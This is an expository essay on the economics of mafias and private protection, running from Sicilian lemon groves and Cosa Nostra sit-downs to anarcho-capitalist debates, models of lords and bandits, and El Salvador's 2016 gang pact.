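In a related essay, *Mafia*, Gambetta (2000) quotes a Neapolitan coachman who complained in 1863 that he had bought a useless horse. A member of the camorra, Naples's counterpart to the mafia, used to check the sales at the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. He was now in jail, and the coachman missed him. The camorra member had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one the year before.

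A hypothetical horse market shows why a buyer and a seller might both tip a mafioso who guarantees their deal. Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 lire to a buyer and a bad one is worth nothing, but the buyer cannot tell them apart. The owner of a sound horse will not sell it for less than 70. If half the horses on offer are bad, a buyer will pay at most 50 for any one of them, so the owners of sound horses do not sell. Each missed sale would have left the buyer and seller 30 lire better off between them. If a mafioso guarantees the horse, and the seller is too afraid of him to cheat, the sale can go ahead, and the mafioso can charge up to 30 lire.

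The guarantor needs some distrust to stay in business, because he couldn't charge anything if all sellers were honest. If one horse in ten is bad, buyers will pay 90 without a guarantee, so the guarantee is worth at most 10. If one in five is bad, it is worth up to 20. Once more than three in ten are bad, no sound horse is sold without his guarantee, and he can charge the full 30.

In Gambetta's view, a protector gains from "regulated injections of distrust", which may explain the blind horse. Cheating a stranger reminds everyone else what happens to people without protection. The victims have to be people who have not paid, since cheating a client would ruin the guarantee. Gambetta allows that the mafioso may have cheated the buyer simply because he was a passing stranger whose business was worth little.

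A protector also has reasons not to guarantee every seller. If the whole market had a good reputation, each seller could benefit from it without paying. Buyers who got good horses year after year might start to think the sellers were honest and deal with them directly, as merchants do when they expect to meet again. So the mafioso backs a few sellers and makes sure buyers know that he is the reason they got good horses. The other sellers cannot win customers back just by offering better horses, so they have to find a protector of their own or learn to frighten people themselves.

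Although everyone in this market is behaving sensibly, Gambetta thinks the result has been disastrous for southern Italy, with high murder rates, poor goods and little innovation. People who dislike the mafia are also more likely to emigrate, which leaves fewer to oppose it.

### A reputation for violence

A mafioso's main asset is a reputation that makes fighting unnecessary, because if he had to fight over every horse he would soon be dead or in prison. Bandiera (2002), in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, cites an estate manager who said that cattle thefts stopped when his farm hired a mafioso as a guard. The guard drew a yearly salary and rarely came to inspect the farm, but he had let people know that he was watching it.

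Mafiosi often earned a reputation for violence by killing someone. The more feared the victim, the more the murder raised the killer's standing, according to the sociologist Pino Arlacchi in *From Man of Honour to Entrepreneur*. After that, they could make a living for years from what people believed they would do. A guard's reputation deterred thieves from robbing a farm, but it also deterred the farmer from dismissing him.

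### Land, lemons and sulphur

If mafiosi began by selling protection, they should have appeared where people needed it most. Economists have tested this idea on nineteenth-century Sicily. After the island abolished feudalism in 1812, the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The barons had kept private armies, but many of the new owners lived in cities and left their land empty at night. Bandits stole cattle, and the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, most of them former criminals. The barons' former guards could now work for anyone who paid them.

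Bandiera argues that dividing the land increased what owners would pay for protection, even if the amount of property to guard did not grow, because protecting one farm sends thieves to the next. Suppose the land in a district yields 100 a year, thieves take everything from an unprotected owner, and the mafia can keep 80 of the 100 safe at no cost to itself. Under her formulas, a single owner pays nothing because there is no rival to outbid.

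If the land is divided between two owners with 50 each, and the mafia protects only one of them, that owner keeps all 50. If it protects both, thieves still take 20 in total, so each keeps 40. Each owner would therefore pay 10 to have the other left out, so each has to pay 10 to stay protected. The mafia collects 20. With three owners it collects 40, with four it collects 60, and with five it collects 80, which is everything its protection saves.

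The mafia would earn less if its protection were perfect. If it could keep all 100 safe, no owner would gain from his neighbour's exclusion and the bidding would stop. With five owners, the mafia earns most by letting thieves take a fifth of the income. Bandiera suggests that the mafia might commission some of the thefts itself.

She describes the landowners as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each did better by paying but all would have done better if nobody had paid. Whether all would have done better depends on how much thieves could have stolen if nobody had hired guards. In the example, thieves would have taken everything, so the five owners are no worse off with the mafia than without it. If thieves could have stolen only 30 of the 100, the owners would have been far better off tolerating the theft.

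Bandiera tested the theory with an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 towns in western Sicily. Prosecutors had reported how active the mafia was, and mayors had reported how the land was divided.

| Mafia activity | Towns with mostly small or medium holdings | Towns with mostly large estates |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22 | 9 |
| **Limited** | 5 | 3 |
| **Medium** | 17 | 3 |
| **Strong** | 11 | 0 |
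| **All towns** | 55 | 15 |

The mafia had a medium or strong presence in about half of the towns with divided land and a fifth of those with large estates. On a scale from 0 to 3, its activity was 0.71 points higher where land was divided. The difference fell to 0.59, and became less certain, after adjusting for the province and the share of land under vines. The mafia was more active where land was divided, as predicted, but land division alone accounts for only 6% of the variation between towns. Large landowners may also have been better at getting the government to send police, which would be a different reason for their towns to have less need of a mafia.

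In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson think the crop mattered more than the size of the farm. Foreign demand for lemons grew after a British naval surgeon showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and Sicily's citrus groves more than tripled in area between 1853 and 1880. By one estimate, a hectare of citrus earned over sixty times the island's average profit. Lemon trees cannot stand frost and take years to bear fruit, so growers in suitable places had few competitors. They also had a lot to lose, because a thief could quickly pick a bucket of valuable fruit.

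In one model, a grower offers the mafia a share of whatever it saves from thieves. In one worked case, the thieves still take 69% of the profit, the mafia gets about 16% and the grower keeps 15%. The grower accepts this split because he would otherwise keep nothing. If profits are five times higher, he keeps almost 40%, while the mafia still gets about 16%. Because that is 16% of a much larger sum, mafiosi should gather where profits are highest.

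Dimico and colleagues went back to the original questionnaires from the inquiry that Bandiera used, which covered more of the island. Lower-court judges had named the most common form of crime in their towns, and those in 44 of 127 towns named the mafia. Its presence was strongly associated with citrus growing, and more reliably than with any other crop or industry. Divided land also explained some of the variation, but there was some evidence of more mafia where large plantations were common, which fits poorly with Bandiera's theory. The University of Manchester's summary of the published study gives the same main conclusion about lemons.

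Lemons explain only part of where the mafia was active. The province of Messina grew the most citrus but had one of the lowest levels of mafia activity. Girgenti, where judges named the mafia in 14 of 17 towns, was the centre of sulphur mining. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, argue that rising foreign demand for sulphur helped the mafia to emerge, for much the same reasons as the lemon boom did.

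These explanations could all be partly right, since each combines valuable property with a weak state. But they do not show that mafiosi were selling a service. A profitable lemon grove attracts thieves, which makes protection worth buying, but it also attracts extortionists. Buonanno and colleagues expect a resource boom to increase both protection and extortion.

### Who creates the danger?

One of the earliest accounts of the mafia came from a lemon grower, Dr Galati, who reported in 1872 that "men of honour" were using violence and extortion to make him sell his grove outside Palermo. Dimico and colleagues, who tell his story, accept that many growers must also have seen offers of protection as extortion rather than a service.

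In practice it is hard to tell protection from extortion. If bandits would take 30 sacks of a farmer's harvest, a guard who charges 25 seems to leave the farmer 5 sacks better off. But if the guard tolerates or sends the bandits, he is partly responsible for the loss he prevents, and the farmer may never find out.

Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who investigated Sicily in 1876, thought that even the people who paid could not tell protection from extortion. Gambetta explains that a payment to avoid a mafioso's hostility could also buy the mafioso's friendship. That friendship might bring help against competitors, lone bandits and dishonest trading partners.

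The price of protection does not show whether a mafia sells it or extorts it. Gambetta writes, in a passage from his book quoted by the Mises Institute, that the price depends partly on the customer's wealth and the seller's whims. A robber would take more from the rich, but a monopolist with something useful to sell would also charge them more.

Franchetti described people who would have made great sacrifices to end the violence but supported it anyway, because anyone who went to the law was too likely to be shot. These people were not choosing freely among suppliers. But the coachman's complaint is good evidence that some clients got a real service, because nobody misses a pure extortionist who has gone to jail. Gambetta argues that an evil organisation can provide a real service, and that the service itself can do great damage to a society.

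Other critics think the theory gives too much weight to markets and too little to politics. A prefect of Palermo, whose report Bandiera quotes, wrote that the upper classes used the mafia to guard their property but also to preserve their dominance. The mafia soon began to deliver votes, which gave elected politicians a reason to leave it alone. These connections could be quite open. Schneider (2018) describes a series of banquets that involved mafia associates and a meat wholesaler with whom they had quarrelled. By the last banquet, about eighty people were taking part, including a mayor and two priests.

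*Weak States* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca, provides the best evidence for the political account (a VoxEU column summarises it). In the early 1890s Sicilian peasants formed socialist leagues, the Fasci, to demand better terms, and a severe drought in 1893 helped the leagues spread. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the mafia to fight the leagues. Since the mafia had no influence on the weather, the economists could use rainfall to separate the effect of the leagues from other differences between towns. They found that the leagues had strengthened the mafia by 1900.

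They then used the same differences in rainfall to estimate the mafia's effects on these towns. The mafia had grown partly because the state was weak, and it then helped keep local government weak. It reduced literacy and the supply of public goods in the 1910s and 1920s, and it weakened political competition for much longer.

The landowners in this account were buying real protection against their own workers' demands. A landowner's payment to a mafioso can therefore be a fair purchase and still fund violence against somebody else.

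### The cost to everyone else

In *The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (2015), Paolo Pinotti estimated the economic damage mafias did in Apulia and Basilicata, two southern Italian regions where they became active only after the 1970s. He compared the two regions with a weighted average of other Italian regions that matched their earlier development. Output per person in Apulia and Basilicata ended up about 16% lower than in this comparison group, and murders rose sharply. Figures for electricity use suggest that economic activity was lost rather than hidden from the tax authorities.

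Two regions are a small sample, and other things happened to them in the same period, including a destructive earthquake in 1980. The comparison regions had the same national government, so Pinotti's estimate is the cost of adding a mafia to a functioning state. That cost could be quite different where the alternative is no protection at all.

Porreca (2025) found a more mixed pattern in American cities. In the 1920s the Italian government cracked down on the mafia's Sicilian strongholds, and many mafiosi fled to the United States. The neighbourhoods where migrants from those strongholds settled went on to become centres of mafia activity. In the short run they had more violence, more imprisonment and less access to finance, but in the long run they had higher incomes, employment and education. Illegal profits may have enriched these neighbourhoods at other people's expense, so the later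 gains do not show that residents got good value for any protection they bought.

### How mafia families judged their own members

Violence also harms mafiosi, because a murder brings a police investigation that can hurt members who had nothing to do with it. Someone who settles a quarrel with a gun bears only part of this harm. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson 2022) describes how the American mafia, La Cosa Nostra, dealt with the problem. Its main evidence is FBI reports from 1959 to 1977, which drew on informants and secret recordings.

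La Cosa Nostra consisted of as many as 26 separate "families" at one time, though most members were not close relatives. Members ran their own rackets and passed part of the proceeds, often a tenth, up to the boss. The rules forbade them to strike one another, on pain of death, and they needed the boss's permission to kill anyone, inside or outside the organisation.

A mafia member with a grievance took it to his captain, who heard both sides and tried to arrange a settlement. If that failed, the boss could hold a "sit-down". Each man's captain usually spoke for him, the boss asked questions, and nobody could leave until it was over. In Buffalo, the boss Steve Magaddino settled a quarrel over a loansharking debt within two days of hearing about it. A boss could enforce his ruling with anything from a reprimand to death, which in effect made him a sovereign within his own family.

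Thompson argues that the boss's share of the profits encouraged him to judge disputes fairly. Suppose violence between members leads to an investigation that costs each of 100 members $10 in illegal earnings. A boss who takes 10% loses $100, far more than any of his men, so he has a strong reason to find a settlement that both sides will accept. But a boss might prevent bloodshed without being fair, by favouring a good earner over a poor one who was unlikely to fight back. One Philadelphia member approached his boss through an intermediary because the other man in the dispute was the boss's close friend.

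No boss could give orders to another family, so after a war in New York in 1931 the families set up the Commission, a panel that eventually had nine bosses. It decided disputes between families by majority vote. It also heard appeals, which gave a boss some reason to avoid rulings that his peers might overturn.

The evidence that these courts worked well comes partly from bosses' memoirs, and a boss has reason to present himself as a peacemaker. The FBI files support the claim that sit-downs were common, but they also record failures. In 1967 Tommy Altamura, a soldier in the Gambino family, asked permission to kill an associate, Tony Esperti, whom he had threatened over territory in Miami Beach. His superiors refused because there had been too many murders in Miami recently. Soon afterwards Esperti shot Altamura dead in front of six witnesses.

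Thompson compares La Cosa Nostra with the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy. The 'Ndrangheta could bribe and intimidate officials more easily, so it had less need to avoid attention. Until 1991 it had no body with the authority to stop feuds between clans, and one such feud killed around 700 people. Mafia murders averaged 2.6 per 100,000 people in Calabria between 1983 and 2012, compared with 0.43 in New York City between 1970 and 2003.

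That sixfold difference exaggerates the contrast. New York had nearly four times as many inhabitants, so the rates imply roughly 50 killings a year in Calabria and just over 30 in New York. Official murder statistics also seldom distinguish killings over trading drugs from killings over control of other people's trade, so Aziani and Calderoni (2026) compiled their own data on Italian mafia homicides from press reports for 2014 to 2024. Stronger evidence for Thompson is that the 'Ndrangheta's feuds declined greatly after it created its own commission in 1991.

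It is harder to tell whether mafiosi built these courts mainly to avoid the police. Thompson's draft plays down the direct costs of fighting, but *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* (Thompson 2024) includes them as well. Wars use up money and men even when the police aren't watching, so it is more convincing that the courts served to avoid both the police and these losses.

A commission does not protect its members from a faction strong enough to take over. The Sicilian families formed one in 1957, but in the early 1980s the Corleonesi, a faction from the town of Corleone, took control by killing their rivals. The historian John Dickie's *Cosa Nostra* compares them to a parasite inside the mafia, itself a parasite on Sicily. Their violence also weakened the code of silence. After they killed half his family, the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta told the authorities all he knew, and nearly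 500 suspects went on trial in Palermo.

Pirate crews elected their captains and gave them far less power than a mafia boss has. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, explain such differences by how easily newcomers can enter a criminal trade. If entry is cheap, competition eats away at everyone's profits, so criminals gain by forming a cartel and punishing members who break its rules. It would be dangerous to let every member kill suspected cheats, because one mistake could start a war. They therefore leave violence to a boss, and accept the risk that he will abuse his power. Pirates needed a ship and a large crew, so they had less to fear from newcomers and less reason to take that risk. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has the costs the other way round, but the theory works only if protection is the cheaper trade to enter.)

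This fits poorly with the idea that a mafioso's main asset is his reputation. Anyone can buy a gun, but a newcomer may have to commit several murders before his guarantee is worth anything. Thompson points to a simpler difference. Pirates worked beyond the reach of the state and had less need to hide than mafiosi, who were surrounded by police and curious neighbours.

### Does more government mean less gang rule?

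If gangs keep order to avoid the police, a stronger state presence could lead them to govern more. *Gang Rule* (2021), by Christopher Blattman, Gustavo Duncan, Benjamin Lessing and Santiago Tobón, examines this possibility in Medellín, Colombia, where street gangs settle disputes, punish thieves and charge for security in many neighbourhoods. The researchers interviewed leaders from 30 criminal groups and learned that governing helped protect the gangs' other business, especially drug sales. Residents who are loyal to the gang and have few complaints are less likely to bring in the police.

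In 1987 the city redrew its internal borders, leaving some blocks closer to state services and security than similar blocks nearby. Three decades later, gangs governed more on the blocks with more state presence. The researchers also worked with the city on an experiment that sharply increased the presence of civilian officials in selected neighbourhoods for about two years. The officials offered services and helped settle disputes, but gang rule did not decrease.

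These results count against the view that gangs govern only because the state is absent. They may not apply to a group that lives mainly on protection fees. A gang with drug profits to defend can afford to offer its services cheaply when the state competes with it, but a group without other income might lose its customers.

Reuter and Paoli (2020) list Japan's yakuza among the standard examples of a mafia. The yakuza have earned money from both crime and services such as debt collection and settling disputes. Curtis Milhaupt and Mark West (summarised by Bandiera) found that over 25 years, yakuza membership tended to be lower when people filed more civil lawsuits. One would expect this if some customers hired gangsters because the courts were too slow or expensive.

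Japan has since put pressure on the customers. By 2011 all its prefectures had rules against businesses paying the yakuza, and banks and landlords increasingly refused to deal with members. The National Police Agency counted about 78,600 members and associates in 2010 and 18,800 at the end of 2024. Tougher policing and an ageing membership also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the loss of customers. The police have become more concerned about loose groups that do not claim to protect anyone and recruit people online to commit fraud and robbery.

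## Do rival protectors keep the peace, fight, or merge into one ruler?

Mafia families and street gangs operate inside states, which limit how far one of them can conquer the rest. Where there is no state, rival protectors could fight openly, agree to leave one another alone, or combine until one of them rules. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which is most likely, partly because some hoped that competing firms could replace the state.

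### Why firms might prefer arbitration

Friedman, who admired Iceland's transferable claims, argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that private firms selling protection could keep the peace with one another. When a burglar robs one firm's customer, that firm may track him down and find that he is another firm's customer. The two firms could fight, but fighting is expensive, so Friedman expects them to agree in advance on an arbitrator for all disputes between their customers.

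Some invented figures show how strong the incentive to arbitrate could be. Two firms have 10,000 customers each and 50 disputes a year with one another. If a fight costs each firm $10,000, fighting over every dispute adds $50 to each customer's yearly bill. If arbitration costs each firm $200 a case, arbitrating every dispute adds only $1 to the bill. A firm that prefers to fight will therefore lose customers to cheaper rivals.

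Nobody can compel the losing firm to accept a ruling. But if it refuses, the other firm will stop accepting rulings too, and they will go back to fighting. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing as long as the firms expect many more disputes.

Friedman also expects competition to produce good laws. Honest people would pay more to live under a law against theft than thieves would pay to escape one, so firms would choose arbitrators who punish theft. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, he adds that he knows of no comparable reason to expect efficient laws from politics. But in this market preferences are weighted by how much people would pay, so a poor person's strong objection to a law may count for less than a rich person's mild liking for it.

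A more serious difficulty is that the losses from fighting will not deter a firm if victory is worth more. As in Skaperdas's example of two armed states, an attacker may accept heavy losses now to be rid of a rival for good. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, study the same choice for countries that could also trade with each other. These countries lose that trade if they go to war, but if they stay at peace they must keep renegotiating their settlement under the threat of war.

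Friedman's defenders can answer that a firm, unlike a government, cannot tax people to pay for a war. It would have to raise the money from customers and investors, who could go elsewhere. That threat restrains a firm with many rivals, but it is weaker against a firm already strong enough to stop its customers from leaving.

### From many firms to a minimal state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick accepted much of Friedman's starting point but argued that it would lead to a state even if nobody intended to create one. He asked what would happen when two protection firms reached different verdicts and fought.

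If one firm usually wins, the loser's customers will switch to the winner because their own firm can't reliably protect them against it. If each firm wins near its own headquarters, customers will move house or change firms until each firm has its own territory. If the firms are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and set up a court of appeal, which makes them parts of one federal system. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single firm or federation.

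Some people may still prefer to enforce their own rights. Nozick thinks the dominant firm is entitled to stop them from punishing its customers by methods it considers unreliable. Anyone might claim the same right, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to act on it. The firm then owes these independents compensation for leaving them less able to defend themselves, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. Nozick calls the result a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory from force, theft and fraud and does little else.

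Nozick's argument gives a good reason to expect one legal system in each area, but a weaker reason to expect one protector, because two companies can accept the same arbitrator and still compete for customers. Iceland's chieftains shared courts for about three centuries while free farmers could choose which chieftain to follow, although a few families eventually acquired most of the chieftaincies.

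The promise of compensation is harder to rely on. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, so he could assume that the dominant firm would do what it morally should. To use his argument as a prediction, we would need a reason why a firm that nobody can resist would pay what it owes to people too weak to demand it.

### Can firms cooperate without forming a cartel?

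The economist Tyler Cowen thinks arbitration itself creates a danger of collusion. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, he points out that customers do not mind if their supermarket is in a price war with other supermarkets, but nobody wants a protection firm whose decisions the other firms ignore. Each firm therefore needs good relations with the rest. Once the firms have a network for settling disputes, they can also agree to raise prices, divide the country into territories and refuse to deal with anyone who undercuts them.

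Suppose nine established protection firms, which together cover 90% of the population, all raise their yearly price from $100 to $150, and a newcomer offers protection for $110. In an ordinary market, the newcomer would soon win many customers. But if the nine refuse to arbitrate with it, its customers cannot peacefully settle disputes with nine-tenths of their neighbours, so most people will keep paying $150.

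According to Cowen, Friedman replied that a network would not need to threaten rogue firms, because firms that settled disputes by force would lose customers anyway. He also expected too many firms to exist for them to collude easily, and he thought businessmen were less hungry for power than politicians. He argued that in both kinds of society, armed men refrain from seizing power mostly because of their own beliefs.

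Cowen doubts that the market alone would ruin every rogue firm, since one that promised never to hand over a guilty customer might attract plenty of business. The network could destroy such a firm by cutting it off or attacking it, but it could then do the same to a firm that merely charged low prices. He does not see a large number of firms as a safeguard, because today's many police forces still cooperate. He argues that the number of independent bodies able to make a final decision is what matters. If very many firms would find it too difficult to cooperate to fix prices, they should also find it too difficult to cooperate to punish outlaws.

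Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, answers that firms need only make agreements in pairs. An established firm that refuses to deal with the newcomer bears the cost of every unsettled dispute between their customers, while all the established firms share the benefit of high prices. Suppose each firm's refusal costs it $10,000 a year and is worth $5,000 to each of the nine established firms. Each refusal brings the nine a total benefit of $45,000, but any one firm would be $5,000 better off if it quietly dealt with the newcomer while the others kept refusing.

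*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) makes the more general point that some cooperation is self-enforcing and some is not. Two firms that agree to arbitrate both want to keep the agreement, because breaking it brings back the fighting, but if they agree to charge $150, each is tempted to charge $140. Firms that can agree to arbitrate therefore may not be able to fix prices. The paper also draws on case studies of how business networks behaved before and after antitrust laws.

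This is a strong reply to the claim that arbitration automatically brings collusion, but Cowen answers that the network can treat any firm that makes a quiet deal with a price-cutter as a price-cutter itself. In the example, a firm would then save $10,000 by making the deal but lose its arbitration agreements with the other eight. The same question arises of whether they would really cut it off, since each would lose something by doing so. As with the Maghribi traders, the punishment works if everyone expects it to, but otherwise may fail.

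A cartel can also let its members set their own prices, so that they have no agreed price to undercut. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, an economic model of private enforcement, describes a mafia this way, as a coalition of local protectors that controls how many members it has but not what they charge. It gives two reasons why such a coalition might last. Members have little to gain from leaving because they already run their businesses as they like, and the coalition keeps a reserve of hangers-on who can move in against a newcomer.

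The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably lose customers even if other firms did little to coordinate against them, and with Caplan that firms may not need a close network. But he thinks the possible harm from collusion is so large that even a small chance of it would put most people off. He proposes that private firms make, judge and enforce the law while a central government prevents collusion and defends the country.

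Hanson's government would have to be stronger than all the firms that might combine against it, so it would be a sovereign. He hopes public opinion would keep it to its two tasks, much as Friedman hopes beliefs would restrain the firms, except that Hanson's government starts out with superior force.

### Peasants, bandits and lords

Friedman's customers can change firms. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) examine what happens when customers cannot switch and protectors compete for land and the people tied to it. The paper begins with people who have no organised protection and can live either by farming or by robbing farmers.

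A peasant puts a share *x* of his effort into guarding his crop and the rest into growing it, so his output is 1 − *x*. He keeps a share *p*(*x*) of that output and bandits take the remainder. In the simplest case *p*(*x*) = *x*, so he ends up with *x*(1 − *x*). If he puts 30% of his effort into guarding, he keeps 30% of an output of 0.7, or 0.21. If he puts in 70%, he keeps 70% of an output of 0.3, which is also 0.21. He does best at 50%, where he keeps half of an output of 0.5, or 0.25.

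Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people could each grow 100 sacks of grain in safety. A peasant who spends half his effort on defence grows 50 sacks, keeps 25 and loses 25 to bandits. People switch between farming and robbery until both bring in the same amount. Each peasant loses enough grain to give one bandit 25 sacks, so half the people become bandits. The 500 peasants grow 25,000 sacks, a quarter of the 100,000 that everyone could have grown, because only half the people farm and they put only half their effort into it.

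Peasants can do better by protecting themselves as a group, with a lookout, a wall or a militia. In one version of the model, if every member gives 1% of his effort to common defence, each gets as much protection as he would from putting 10% into defending himself alone. They would do best if each gave 25% to common defence and another 12.5% to private defence, which would leave everyone with 39 sacks.

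But nobody can make members give more to the common defence. A member who gives more bears the whole loss but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. Each member gives about 6% and ends up with 35 sacks in a group of two, but gives a quarter of 1% and ends up with 27 in a group of ten. Self-governing groups therefore tend to stay only as large as they need to be to organise a common defence.

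A lord can solve this problem by hiring guards and driving out the bandits, but he then demands tribute. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that he cannot credibly promise to take less than his power allows, so peasants spend effort protecting their crops from him, as they did from the bandits. If he is as good at taking grain as the bandits were, each peasant still grows 50 sacks and keeps 25. With 200 guards, 800 peasants and no bandits, output rises to 40,000 sacks. The peasants and guards still get only 25 each, which leaves the lord 15,000 before he pays the elite troops who watch the guards.

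An organised lord may well be better than bandits at taking grain. In one of the paper's examples, this leads peasants to spend two-thirds of their effort on resisting him, and they keep only about 15 sacks. The table summarises these results and leaves out the cost of the elite troops except where lords compete.

| Who provides protection | Total output, in sacks | What an ordinary person gets |
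|---|---|---|
| **Each peasant alone** | 25,000 | 25 |
| **Self-governing groups of two** | 35,000 | 35 |
| **Self-governing groups of ten** | 27,000 | 27 |
| **One lord, as good at taking as bandits** | 40,000 | 25 |
| **One lord, better at taking than bandits** | 30,000 | 15 |
| **Many competing lords, as good at taking as bandits** | About 25,000 | 25 |

The last row shows what happens when a lord's profit of 15,000 sacks attracts rivals. Each lord must hire warriors to defend his land and try to seize more, and these warriors grow nothing. New lords keep appearing until a lord earns hardly more than a peasant. At that point all 1,000 people, whatever their occupation, get about 25 sacks each, so total output is about 25,000 sacks. Fighting each other has used up everything the lords gained by driving out the bandits.

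In this case competition ruins the lords' profits without changing what peasants get. If the lords are also better than bandits at taking grain, ordinary people are worse off than they would have been with no organised protection. The waste is greater when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small advantage in fighting effort brings a large gain in territory, because each lord then hires more warriors. (The economist Jack Hirshleifer built his own model of how anarchy breaks down around decisiveness.)

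Self-governing groups give ordinary people the most, but Konrad and Skaperdas find that they cannot survive beside lords. In their example with two lords, members of a self-governing group must spend half their effort just on staying independent. They still have to guard against bandits with what is left. In a group of two, each member ends up with about 12 sacks, so he would be better off giving in to a lord and keeping 25. (The formula printed in the paper gives about 5, apparently because of a slip in the algebra, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

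A larger group could share the burden of fighting lords, but its members would contribute even less to guarding against bandits. Konrad and Skaperdas tested this result only for particular formulas and do not rule out that self-government could survive under others. They mention the city-states of ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible exceptions, though these excluded most of their inhabitants from power.

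### The bandit who settles down

The economist Mancur Olson was more hopeful about what a single ruler would do for his subjects. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) contrasts roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, so have no reason to leave anything behind, with a stationary bandit, who keeps control of a place and robs it regularly. Because he also wants a share of next year's harvest, the stationary bandit takes only a predictable share of this one and keeps other thieves away. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects seemed to prefer his heavy taxes to raids by roving bandits.

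A simple example illustrates the ruler's incentive. A farmer would grow 100 sacks if he could keep them all, and he grows one sack less for each percentage point of tribute. A ruler who demands everything gets nothing the next year. He gets 16 sacks whether he demands 20% of a harvest of 80 or 80% of a harvest of 20. He does best at 50%, where the farmer grows 50 sacks and each of them gets 25. Since the ruler then receives half of any increase in the harvest, he also has a reason to improve the land, and will spend a sack on drainage if it adds more than two to the harvest.

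Olson's ruler can fix his share in advance, whereas the lord in Konrad and Skaperdas's model takes whatever he can. This is the main reason their conclusions differ. If a farmer trusts the ruler to take only half, he can put his effort into growing grain. If he expects the ruler to take all the grain he can find, he will put much of that effort into hiding it. Rulers sometimes build a reputation for moderation, because they collect tribute from the same people every year.

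Olson recognised that a stationary bandit who fears losing power soon has the same incentives as a roving one, because he may not be there for the next harvest. Rival lords who might conquer each other at any time therefore do damage beyond the cost of their warriors, since the threat gives each lord a reason to strip his own land.

### Can several powers survive together?

War among protectors is wasteful, but it may not end with a single winner, because the other protectors have a reason to stop anyone who comes close to winning. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that all want as much as they can get of a single resource, which also gives them the strength to defeat each other. No outside power enforces their agreements. They conclude that every state keeps its independence in at least one such world, though an abstract one.

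An invented example shows how this can happen. Three lords, Anna, Boris and Clara, have 40, 35 and 25 units of strength. The stronger side always wins a war and takes the loser's strength, while equal sides cannot defeat each other. Anna and Boris could conquer Clara together. But if either ended up with more than 50 units, that lord could then conquer the other, so they would have to divide Clara's strength to leave each with exactly 50, with Anna gaining 10 units and Boris 15.

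Clara can offer Anna the same 10 units without a war. If Anna accepts, Anna has 50 units, Boris has 35 and Clara has 15. Boris must now defend Clara, because if Anna took any more she could conquer him next. Boris and Clara cannot safely fight each other either, since any losses would leave Anna stronger than both of them together. Anna cannot beat the two of them combined. All three survive, but Clara has given up two-fifths of her strength.

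This peace depends on everybody knowing exactly how strong the others are. If Anna really has 52 units, she can conquer both. It also depends on allies arriving in time, which may be hard if the attacker can win quickly.

Other models of three parties have less peaceful results. In the usual theory of bargaining between two states, there is always a division that both prefer to war, provided that each knows the other's strength and can trust it to keep an agreement. *More Dangerous than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) finds that three states may go to war even when these conditions hold. A third state could cause trouble because two can often do better by joining against the other, which then has a reason to tempt one of them away.

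A common enemy can also encourage two powers to unite. In *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, the threat of war from a third party influences whether two political units merge. Boris and Clara, who can resist Anna only by staying together, might decide that one government would be safer than an alliance. Balancing against Anna could then prevent conquest but still reduce the number of rulers from three to two.

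These models show that rivalry can lead to peace, war or merger, but not how often each happens. Learning that requires studying what real protectors do when their relations change.

### A pact between gangs in El Salvador

El Salvador is an unusually good example because two violent rivals suddenly made peace. MS-13 and Barrio 18, which together have 87% of the country's gang members, lived mainly on extortion and fought over territory where they could collect it. In 2015 the country had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. On 26 March 2016 the gangs' leaders unexpectedly announced that they would respect each other's borders and stop attacking each other's members.

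The government helped arrange an earlier truce in 2012, but this time the gangs negotiated directly, with some help from religious leaders. They set up a committee of 12 to deal with breaches. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one gang representative said. The murder rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and then stayed roughly constant until 2019.

In *Market Structure and Extortion*, Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024) studied how the pact affected extortion, using records from a large wholesale distributor that trucked consumer goods and medicines across the country. When a gang stopped a truck, the driver had to call the company's security team, which confirmed the price with the gang and wrote it down. The records cover more than 50,000 payments between 2012 and 2019, averaging about $8 each.

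Brown and colleagues looked at how extortion payments changed after the pact in municipalities where both gangs had been active. They identified these municipalities from police records of which gang had committed each murder. They compared the changes there with those in places where one gang had committed nearly all the gang murders, since the pact should have changed little in those places. Extortion was higher where the gangs competed, but comparing levels alone would have been misleading because the gangs had more reason to fight over places with more money to collect.

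Killings involving gangs fell in the contested municipalities and hardly changed in the others. Extortion payments had followed similar trends in both groups before the pact. Afterwards they rose by about 20 to 25% in the contested municipalities relative to the others, and by 35% in the more developed ones. The result was similar when the economists measured competition by prisoners' gang membership and home towns, and when they accounted for a police campaign that began around the same time.

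The gangs did not demand money more often, but they demanded more each time. Brown and colleagues think the gangs had been using their members to fight each other and could now use them to watch and threaten businesses. Consistent with this, arrests of gang members for making threats increased after the pact. The rise in extortion also became clear only after about four months, which fits if gangs needed time to reorganise.

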